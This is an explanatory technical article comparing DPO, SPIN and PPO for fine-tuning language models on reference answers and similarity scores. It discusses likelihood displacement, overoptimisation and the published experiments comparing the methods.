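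Most of the effects should have the same direction under PPO. A reward that rises with length also favours long answers in PPO, and references of 670 tokens penalise a model limited to 512 whichever algorithm computes the update. Poor references should also harm PPO training, since they did harm with both SFT and GRPO.

The effects may differ in size under PPO, because basic PPO doesn't rescale the scores for each question as GRPO does. If the 1.5B model deteriorated because GRPO enlarged meaningless differences in ROUGE-L, PPO might have damaged it more slowly. The same rescaling may have helped *BLEUBERI*, which trained on questions where BLEU started low and the differences between answers may have been small. In that case, PPO would need a higher learning rate or rescaled rewards to make the same progress, and its value model would have to learn to predict those small differences.

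## How DPO uses the same reference answers

DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same penalised objective that PPO maximises, so the two methods share a theoretical optimum, although they train on different data.

### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

Under the KL penalty, the optimal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and divides by the constant $Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

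$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The optimal model and the starting model therefore determine the reward, up to a constant for each question. In the drug example with $\beta = 0.25$, the probability of the wrong near-copy rose from 0.20 to 0.45 and that of the right paraphrase fell from 0.50 to 0.19. The formula gives a reward difference of $0.25 \times [\log(0.45/0.20) - \log(0.19/0.50)] \approx 0.44$, which is the difference between the two answers' ROUGE-L scores.

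The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how people choose between two options. The probability that someone prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent. Both answers belong to the same question, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels when we substitute the first formula into the second. This makes the method practical, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. Replacing the unknown optimal model with the model in training, and maximising the probability of the labels, gives the DPO loss:

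$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average is over the pairs in the dataset. The implicit reward is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero for every answer at the start of training, so the loss starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

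The gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down. The weight in front starts at half of $\beta$ and shrinks as the implicit reward of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model produce degenerate text.

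DPO's implicit reward can provably represent any reward function, up to a constant for each question. But the optimum it shares with PPO depends on labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model and on pairs that cover the possible answers, and a dataset with one reference answer per question provides neither.

### Preferring the reference to the model's own output

DPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer to each question, and a stored reference answer supplies only the preferred one. The simplest way to get the rejected answer is to have the model generate it. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced this method as SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. In each iteration, the model generates a new answer to each question, then trains to prefer the reference answers to its own. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) explains that the frozen model in the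 loss stays fixed within an iteration and then takes on the newly trained weights.

With the usual logistic loss, SPIN's objective has the same form as DPO's, but Chen and colleagues justify it differently. They describe a game in which the new model learns to tell reference answers from the old model's outputs, and the old model's successor is trained to produce outputs that pass for references. Their argument doesn't assume that people prefer the references. Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops only when the model's distribution of answers equals the distribution that produced the references. If we treat a question's single stored answer as the whole distribution, the target is a model that always writes that answer. SFT has the same target, as does PPO on a similarity score with no KL penalty.

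The experiments started from a seven-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on about 200,000 dialogues, and reused 50,000 of those for SPIN. The average over six tests on a public leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 63.16. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. The first iteration added 2.66 points to the leaderboard average, the second added 1.32, and later gains approached zero. Two more passes of ordinary SFT added less than one point. Chen and colleagues also compared SPIN with a DPO model trained on about 62,000 new pairs labelled by GPT-4. SPIN roughly matched it after one iteration and passed it after two.

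One of their examples shows why the label can be useful. The starting model was asked how commuters in Southampton travel, and it gave made-up exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. The reference answer included a disclaimer about having no current data and named buses as the usual choice. After one iteration, the model's answer no longer included the percentages. The references in this dataset came from OpenAI's models, which were probably stronger than the model being trained, so the assumption that the reference was better should usually have held.

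Later work found SPIN less stable. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran it on similar models and saw its average score peak at iteration 2 and then fall. They attribute this to SPIN's objective. If the model's output is identical to the reference, the two halves of the pair cancel, so the loss is 0.693 whatever the weights are and the pair provides no training signal. Their alternative trains the model to classify each answer separately as real or generated, so the loss still depends on the weights when the two texts match. With 50,000 reference answers, it outperformed SFT on 200,000.

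The explanation is only partly convincing. A pair of identical texts produces no gradient. But if the model has only learned to produce answers of the same kind as the references, the two texts still differ. Because the loss is convex, its average over all possible pairs is then lowest when the model stays as it is. However, training uses only one pair per question, and the model can lower the loss on that pair by favouring whatever happens to distinguish the stored text from the sampled one, so late iterations may mostly fit noise.

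In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found that during SPIN's iterations, the reference answers had higher implicit rewards than the model's outputs but lower probabilities. This can happen because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed, whereas generation depends on the probability itself. Suppose the reference's log-probability rises from −80 to −60 while the output's stays at −30. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reference leads by 2 in implicit reward, yet the output remains $e^{30}$ times as likely. Their method, T-SPIN, removes the frozen model from the loss. It also adds a third answer, written by the original model, which training ranks below the current model's output. This still provides a training signal when outputs and references converge, but it adds the assumption that newer outputs are better than older ones.

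### Ranking two outputs by similarity

The other way to build a pair is to sample several answers and use scores to choose between them. *Preference Optimization for Molecular Language Models* (2023) sets out the general method, which is to assign a number to each generated sequence and label the one with the higher number as preferred. Current practice with language models is similar. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four answers to each prompt, scoring them with a judge model, and pairing the best with the worst. The developers discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit bias towards length.

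Neither project scored answers by similarity to a reference, but BLEU or ROUGE-L could be used in the same step. DPO would then train on the score's errors. Of the four answers about the drug, the correct paraphrase has the lowest ROUGE-L, so it would be the rejected answer in any group where it appeared with another answer. If the group also contained the near-copy, "The drug raises blood pressure", but not the reference, DPO would train the model to prefer that false statement to the correct paraphrase.

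The label also discards the size of the difference between the scores. At the start of training, a pair with scores of 0.80 and 0.36 has the same weight as a pair with scores of 0.41 and 0.40. Pairing the best of several answers with the worst avoids some of these near-ties, but it doesn't help when the score ranks answers wrongly.

### Does DPO avoid the proxy?

DPO removes several parts of PPO. It computes no reward in the training loop and has no value model, so value-model errors can't occur. The model doesn't generate answers while it trains, although SPIN has it generate new ones between iterations. The reference answer enters the loss as text, so the model can learn from it without sampling it first. This removes the form of lost exploration in which PPO never finds the better answer.

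The labels in SPIN's pairs still rank answers the way exact match does, with the reference above everything else. In the drug example, the starting model writes the right paraphrase half the time, so half of the pairs would reject it. ROUGE-L makes a different error by rewarding the near-copy. SPIN's labels never rank a wrong answer above a right one unless the reference is itself wrong, but they count every other right answer as a mistake.

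DPO works best on the pair with the near-copy. Both sentences begin "The drug", so the terms for those two words cancel. The sentences first differ at the verb, where the update favours "lowers" over "raises".

If two answers are equally good, unbiased labels would mark each one as the winner half the time, and the loss would be lowest when their implicit rewards were equal. If people preferred the reference in 70 per cent of comparisons, the loss would be lowest when its implicit reward was higher by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. If the reference always wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same balance for a single step, in which DPO makes an answer more likely when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance that the model currently implies. When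 the reference is always labelled the winner, its apparent chance of winning is 100 per cent, which the model's implied chance can never reach.

Training can widen the gap through any consistent difference between the references and the model's outputs. If the references are shorter, or never open with a greeting, the model can fit many of the preference labels by learning that style, even if its answers don't become more accurate.

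### A lower loss with a less likely answer

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the preferred answer's change in log-probability and the rejected answer's. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected answer's by 30. The implicit rewards are −0.5 and −3, the gap is 2.5, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-2.5}) \approx 0.079$. The loss has fallen by almost 90%, even though the preferred answer is now about 148 times less likely than it was before training.

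| Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Gap in implicit reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +5 | −20 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| −5 | −30 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| −100 | −125 | 2.5 | 0.079 |

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. Adding the same number to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the last three rows have the same loss. The gradient can't repair the damage afterwards either, because the weight on the pair shrinks as the gap widens. At a gap of 2.5, it has dropped from 0.5 to 0.076.

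Lowering the rejected answer's probability is often the easier way to widen the gap. An answer with a probability of 0.1 can gain at most 2.3 in log-probability, but it can lose any amount. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that training can minimise the loss by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, whatever happens to the preferred answer's probability.

When DPO lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, other answers must become more likely. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the lost probability can go especially to answers that were already likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a minimal example with three answers. One label prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and the third answer never appears in the data. The loss is equally low for a model that splits its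 probability between the first two and for one that always gives the third. In the same paper, a small network trained on a single preference between two sequences gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied which answers gain probability when the preferred answers lose it. They define likelihood displacement as a drop in the preferred answers' average log-probability while the loss decreases. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

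In their simplest experiment, they ran SFT on the preferred words, then applied DPO to a single question that asked whether the model agreed with a statement and took a one-word answer. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, with most of the loss going to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained the one-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. These figures are averages over ten runs.

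A language model produces a vector for the context, and each word's logit is the dot product of this vector with the word's own vector. A DPO step moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. When these two word vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and moving in the remaining direction may raise some other word's logit more than the preferred word's.

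A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this favours the opposite meaning. The vector $(-1, 0)$ represents "No", $(-1.5, 1)$ represents "Never" and $(1, 0)$ represents "Yes", where the first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. "No" minus "Never" is $(0.5, -1)$. A step of size $\eta$ in that direction changes the logit of "No" by $-0.5\eta$, of "Never" by $-1.75\eta$ and of "Yes" by $+0.5\eta$. The loss falls because the logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never". But "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from it also means moving towards "Yes".

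For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

$H^+$ is the sum of the context vectors that the model produces before each token of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. When models were trained on subsets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores, the preferred answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in those with the lowest scores. The edit distance between the two answers did not predict the effect. So we can't tell from the wording alone whether training on a pair such as "lowers" and "raises" risks making the preferred answer less likely.

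The most serious result is that DPO made models refuse unsafe requests less often, although the only aim of the training was to make them refuse. For each unsafe request, Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from a model and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused often, so in more than 70 per cent of pairs both answers were refusals, and another reward model chose between them. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and a smaller Gemma model's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

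SPIN could create similar pairs. As the model improves, more of its outputs will be correct answers that resemble the reference, but they will still be labelled as rejected. Nobody seems to have measured how displacement on such pairs relates to correctness. The risk may be smaller when the reference comes from another source. Razin and colleagues also trained on responses written by various models and labelled by people. On that data, the preferred answers became more likely and refusals did not collapse.

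A fall in the preferred answer's probability isn't always harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that the starting model has usually been trained on the preferred answers with SFT, so almost any movement away from it will make those answers less likely on average. In the paper's experiments, output quality first improved as these answers became less likely, and got worse only after a certain point.

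### Repairs

One fix is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. The SFT term is easy to add when reference answers are available, but it pushes the model harder towards one wording, including any errors in it.

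Guo and colleagues change the penalty instead. They show that the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, splits into two parts. One raises or lowers each answer's probability according to how often it is preferred, and the other keeps the model near its starting point. The second part needs no labels, so it could cover every possible answer, but standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs. Their method, PRO, treats all the unlabelled answers as one extra answer, which gets the remaining probability. If both labelled answers become less likely, the extra answer becomes more likely, and the penalty reflects the change.

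Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance. In their method, SquaredPO, the constant $\beta$ becomes $\beta$ divided by the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_0$, separately for each answer. If the preferred answer falls to a tenth of its starting probability, its coefficient is ten times as large, which counteracts a further fall. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the starting model's:

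| Passes over the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63 per cent kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO. The new loss clearly prevents the decline, but its win rate of 51 per cent is hardly better than no training. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so better results may be possible. They prove that their condition on the distance measure is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

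### Overoptimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* contains the broadest test of what happens as training continues. It covers DPO and two related methods, IPO, which trains toward a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one, and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries, using seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

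Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting points. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was the most robust. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but didn't remove the decline. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these curves, but a simple quadratic in the same distance fitted about as well, so the fit is weak evidence that the cause is the same as in PPO.

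The cause of the errors probably differs in one respect. PPO samples new answers, and a faulty reward model may score them too highly. DPO samples no answers, and its errors arise because the preference pairs leave the probabilities of all other answers largely undetermined. The implicit reward is computed from those probabilities, so if it is too high for a bad answer outside the data, the model is already more likely to write that answer than it was before training.

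### What the loss curve can't show

A DPO loss curve often looks reassuring because the task is easy. The pairs stay fixed, as in any supervised training, and the model only has to separate two known texts. The loss would fall the same way even if the labels were wrong, both answers were becoming less likely, or the model had learned to recognise the references by their length.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found no clear relationship between the loss and GPT-4's judgement of the summaries across checkpoints of the same model size. The share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was no more informative. Larger models ranked more pairs correctly and wrote better summaries, so a plot that combines all sizes can show a correlation between the two.

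A smooth DPO loss curve is therefore no evidence that DPO worked better than PPO, even if the PPO reward curve rises and falls. The PPO curve shows how similar newly sampled answers are to the references, so it can reveal that the model's output has got worse by that measure. The DPO loss is computed without sampling new answers and measures how well the model separates stored pairs. Its scale also depends on $\beta$. In the worked pair, doubling $\beta$ to 0.2 in the formula reduces the loss from 0.079 to 0.007 without changing any probability.

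Plotting DPO's implicit reward instead wouldn't help, because it is zero at the start by definition and has no fixed relation to BLEU or ROUGE-L. A fair comparison requires sampling answers to the same held-out questions from checkpoints of both models, with the same settings, and grading them by a measure that neither method used in training.

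## Experiments that compare PPO with DPO

DPO outperformed PPO in the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, but PPO did better in two broader studies a year later. In most of these experiments, DPO trained directly on preference pairs, while PPO trained on the scores of a reward model fitted to the same pairs.

### Sentiment and summaries

Rafailov and colleagues first compared PPO and DPO on a task with a known reward. The model had to continue a film review from its first two to eight tokens, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the result was. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to label all six pairs for each opening.

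The researchers trained DPO on these pairs. They ran one version of PPO with a reward model fitted to the same pairs and another, PPO-GT (for "ground truth"), with the classifier's own scores. Including two simpler baselines, there were 22 runs, which covered four strengths of the KL limit for PPO and four for DPO. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the average true reward on test openings and the KL divergence from the starting model, and plotted the two against each other. Comparing the methods on reward alone would be misleading, because a method can often gain more reward by moving the model further from its starting point.

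DPO had the highest reward at every KL, even compared with PPO-GT. PPO-GT didn't use a learned reward, so errors in one can't explain the result. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has the highest expected reward possible at its KL, so PPO-GT must not have reached that optimum. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients were the cause. PPO reduces this noise by subtracting an estimate of the expected reward, but a value model may learn that estimate badly. In DPO, the corresponding term cancels within each pair.

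The data also suited DPO unusually well. The starting model wrote every answer, and the labels compared each answer with three others, so the pairs covered the kind of text the model was likely to write. A dataset with one reference answer per question doesn't provide this coverage.

In the Reddit summarisation experiment, both methods started from the same SFT model and learned from the human preferences that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones in about 61 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent for PPO at its best sampling temperature. People preferred DPO's summary to PPO's in 58 per cent of 272 responses. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26 per cent.

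The paper's dialogue experiment provides little evidence about PPO. The researchers could not find a prompt or sampling temperature that made a publicly available PPO model better than a smaller base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough substitute for PPO.

### An answer that appears in no pair

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) questioned DPO's advantage on theoretical and practical grounds. Their theoretical example has three possible answers. The starting model assigns probability 0.5 to each of the first two and 0 to the third. In the only training pair, the first answer is preferred to the second.

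If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for the first and second answers, the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$$

The loss is lowest when $b = 0$, whatever $a$ is. A model that gives the first answer 10 per cent of the time and the third 90 per cent therefore fits the data perfectly, although no label favours the third answer. PPO can't produce this model, because the KL penalty rules out any answer with a starting probability of zero. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every solution PPO can reach through a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach some DPO solutions.

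Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so PPO's protection is weaker in practice. Suppose the third answer starts at 0.001 and the other two share the rest equally. If the reward model wrongly scores the third answer 1 point above the first, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalised optimum makes the third about 44 times as likely as the first. A learned reward model can make this mistake because the pairs contain no information about the third answer. A similarity score doesn't have this gap because it is defined for every possible text, though the score may still be wrong.

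In a small simulation with eight questions and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer that was missing from the preference pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also scored some missing answers too high, but PPO with a KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

Xu and colleagues then tested how much DPO depends on where its preference pairs come from. They took a seven-billion-parameter model, already tuned on general instructions, and trained it with a public dataset of preferences about safety. After DPO, 55.4 per cent of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5 per cent after PPO. Running SFT on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the DPO figure to 71.8 per cent. They then tried iterated DPO, in which each round instead used new answers sampled from the latest model and labelled by a reward model. After four rounds, 99.9 per cent of answers were safe,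 but the model was still much less helpful than the PPO model, scoring −2.96 for helpfulness compared with +1.69.

Much of DPO's deficit on safety therefore came from training on text unlike the model's own output. Reference answers usually come from people or other models, so training on them could cause the same problem.

### Settings that can make PPO fail

PPO can perform badly even when the reward is almost perfect. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, Xu and colleagues gave a reward of 10 to a program that passed every test and 0 to any other. They added three changes to a basic PPO setup, one after another. The table shows results for a 34-billion-parameter model. The APPS columns give the share of problems solved in five attempts, and the last column gives the share solved in 1,000 attempts on CodeContests, a harder collection.

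| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving KL anchor | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages to a common mean and spread. The last change replaces the frozen starting model in the KL penalty with a running average of the trained model's recent weights, so the penalty no longer keeps the model close to where it started.

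Basic PPO cut the success rate on introductory problems by more than half, and the full setup raised it above SFT's. On a dialogue task with a learned reward model, the same three changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718. Batch size may have mattered so much on APPS because rewards there are all or nothing, and a small batch of hard problems may contain very few successes.

A researcher who tested only the basic setup would have concluded that PPO makes programming models worse. The PPO-GT results in the sentiment experiment may also depend on the setup, although Rafailov and colleagues had tuned one of their two versions of PPO-GT.

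### Dialogue and code

With the full setup, PPO beat DPO on dialogue. Both started from a seven-billion-parameter model and used a public dataset of human preferences about assistants' answers. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42 per cent of direct comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. Against iterated DPO, PPO won 36 per cent of comparisons and lost 28 per cent.

The programming experiments come closer to training on stored answers. On APPS, the base model wrote five programs for each problem, and Xu and colleagues labeled them as preferred or rejected based on test results. When none passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. PPO received the test results directly as its reward and never used the stored solutions.

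Iterated DPO did worse than SFT at every model size. On introductory problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 34.2 per cent after iterated DPO, 38.6 per cent after SFT and 44.4 per cent after PPO. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 20.9 per cent after iterated DPO, 30.0 per cent after SFT and 29.4 per cent after PPO, so PPO's advantage over SFT appeared only in the larger models. The study doesn't report results separately for problems that used stored solutions, so we can't tell whether the pairs containing those solutions helped or hurt.

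On CodeContests, a model trained with ordinary DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs wrote meaningless code after one pass and solved no problems. Likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes even the preferred answers less likely, might explain this collapse, but Xu and colleagues don't report the probabilities that would confirm it. In a stricter test, where each model could submit only ten of its 1,000 programs, the SFT model solved 15.2 per cent of the problems, iterated DPO 3.2 per cent and PPO 22.4 per cent.

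### How much the algorithm matters

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, varied the data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training questions separately. They started from Tülu 2, an openly released instruction-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, and averaged results over six categories covering 11 benchmarks. To compare algorithms, they trained the DPO model and PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs. During PPO training, the model generated its own answers to the questions from those pairs.

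| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (human choices between assistants' answers) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (model-generated) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (model-generated) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The model scored 56.8 before this training. PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding, while DPO led by 2.5 points on truthfulness. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO badly damaged the model's safety, and the two methods differed by less than one point on the other four datasets.

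The choice of data mattered much more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The best results came from data in which a model had rated separate aspects of each answer, such as its helpfulness, and the ratings were averaged. Ivison and colleagues also found that the quality of the preference labels mattered more than the quality of the answers. If that holds for pairs built from reference answers, writing better references may help less than correcting labels that reject good answers.

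Better reward models had little effect on the overall average. Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised it from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain came from school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53 to 58 per cent. Training on questions from the same maths collection raised that accuracy to 62 per cent, but adding more maths and coding questions to the general mix didn't improve the overall average.

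With longer training, scores on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, kept improving while scores on maths and exact instruction-following got worse. Stopping at another point or using fewer benchmarks could have led to a different conclusion from the same runs.

A final experiment used an eight-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3 family. According to the paper's text, DPO did better than PPO, but two of the three PPO runs in its table scored higher than DPO. DPO scored 64.1, while PPO scored 64.9 with a small reward model, 65.8 with a large one, and 58.9 with the large one and the mixed questions.

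### No gain from PPO in Bielik

PPO's lead over DPO in 2024 did not hold for every project. In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) describe an 11-billion-parameter model for Polish. They trained a Polish reward model on preference data, but PPO with this reward model gave no improvement over DPO. They chose DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO that adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the starting model.

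Their training set had 72,000 pairs, some written by people and others by language models. Judge models scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the team removed pairs whose scores differed by less than two points. The aim was mainly a consistent style, including formatting and the layout of mathematics. In describing this training, the team gives no scores or settings for PPO. Given the APPS results, it is hard to know whether the problem was PPO itself, its settings or the Polish reward model.

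### Should the two methods differ at all?

Swamy and colleagues asked why PPO should ever have an advantage over DPO. DPO uses the loss for training a reward model, with the reward written in terms of the language model's probabilities. If the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards, both therefore have the same best fit to the preference pairs. They proved that training a language model on that reward then produces the same model as DPO, assuming exact optimisation and a language model that can represent the solution.

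Sampling new answers doesn't add information about people's preferences either, because the reward model that labels them learned those preferences only from the original pairs.

A related proof applies directly to reference answers. It concerns a version of SPIN, the method that prefers the reference $y^*$ to the model's own output $y$, with a linear loss in place of the usual logistic one. If the outputs are freshly sampled, the average gradient is

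$$-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term is zero because the model's probabilities sum to 1. This leaves the SFT gradient, so the rejected answers add only noise. With the usual loss, every pair has a weight of one half at the start of an iteration, and the average first step is again in the SFT direction. Later steps differ because the weights change and the rejected answers come from the older model. Any lasting advantage of SPIN over SFT must come from those later steps.

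Experiments nevertheless contradict the general equivalence. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO both offline and online so a difference between optimisers couldn't affect the result. Offline DPO trained on the original preference pairs. Online DPO sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same pairs, and used the best and worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across several dataset sizes.

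The researchers tested several explanations for the difference. Both versions used the same number of training steps and the same penalty, so neither factor could account for it. Almost tripling the number of posts used for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. Online training still improved an offline DPO model when all the original pairs came from one SFT model, so the benefit didn't depend on giving the reward model a wider variety of text.

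Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches only for models that do well under such rules. As evidence, reward models much smaller than the summarising model were almost as good at picking the best of several summaries. Swamy and colleagues consider this the explanation that held up best in their tests, but they don't claim to have ruled out the others.

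### ROUGE-L without an online advantage

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. One test used ROUGE-L against a single human-written summary, so it is the closest of these experiments to training on one reference answer. The researchers sampled summaries, ranked them by ROUGE-L to make pairs, and trained a model on the pairs with offline DPO. They also fitted a reward model to the pairs and used it for a round of online DPO.

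The online round didn't improve ROUGE-L. Another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the model still had room to improve. In a separate test with two-word summaries, online training added only about one point to the win rate.

Swamy and colleagues explain the ROUGE-L result by noting that a reward model would have to memorise the human summary of every post to reproduce the score. PPO on a similarity score avoids this difficulty because the program computes the exact score of each new output from the reference answer. The experiment therefore shows that a learned imitation of ROUGE-L gave no advantage, not that online training with ROUGE-L is useless. Because ROUGE-L was also the test measure, the experiment doesn't show whether the summaries got better.

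### The missing comparison

A limited search found no published study that compares PPO trained on similarity to one reference answer with DPO trained on pairs built from the same answers.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Bidirectional Chains of Thought and Reward Mechanisms*, trained a question-answering model on Chinese cultural heritage with a reward based on keywords and the longest common subsequence, which ROUGE-L also uses. The comparisons they list are with prompting, distillation and other ways of preparing training data, so they don't show whether PPO or DPO works better.

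*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tests DPO on a model trained to reconstruct a text from another model's internal representation of it. In one experiment, the researchers ranked candidate reconstructions by their BERTScore against the original text and built 18,295 pairs from the rankings. After one round of DPO on these pairs, BERTScore had hardly changed, and the reconstructions preserved the text's gist and details slightly less well. DPO on pairs ranked by a language model's judgement of gist or detail clearly improved both, even though BERTScore fell. The algorithm was the same each time, so the different results came from the rewards and the pairs selected with them.

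The larger comparisons of PPO and DPO didn't test PPO against a single reference answer. Their PPO runs used rewards from a classifier, a learned reward model or program tests. These rewards have errors too, but none penalises a right answer for being worded differently from a stored one. So if PPO did badly with a single reference answer, the cause could be either the scoring method or the algorithm.

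If DPO on SPIN's pairs gave more right answers than PPO on ROUGE-L, the difference could come entirely from their training targets. Even a perfect optimiser trained on ROUGE-L can lower the share of right answers, as in the drug example, while SPIN's pairs always prefer the reference answer.
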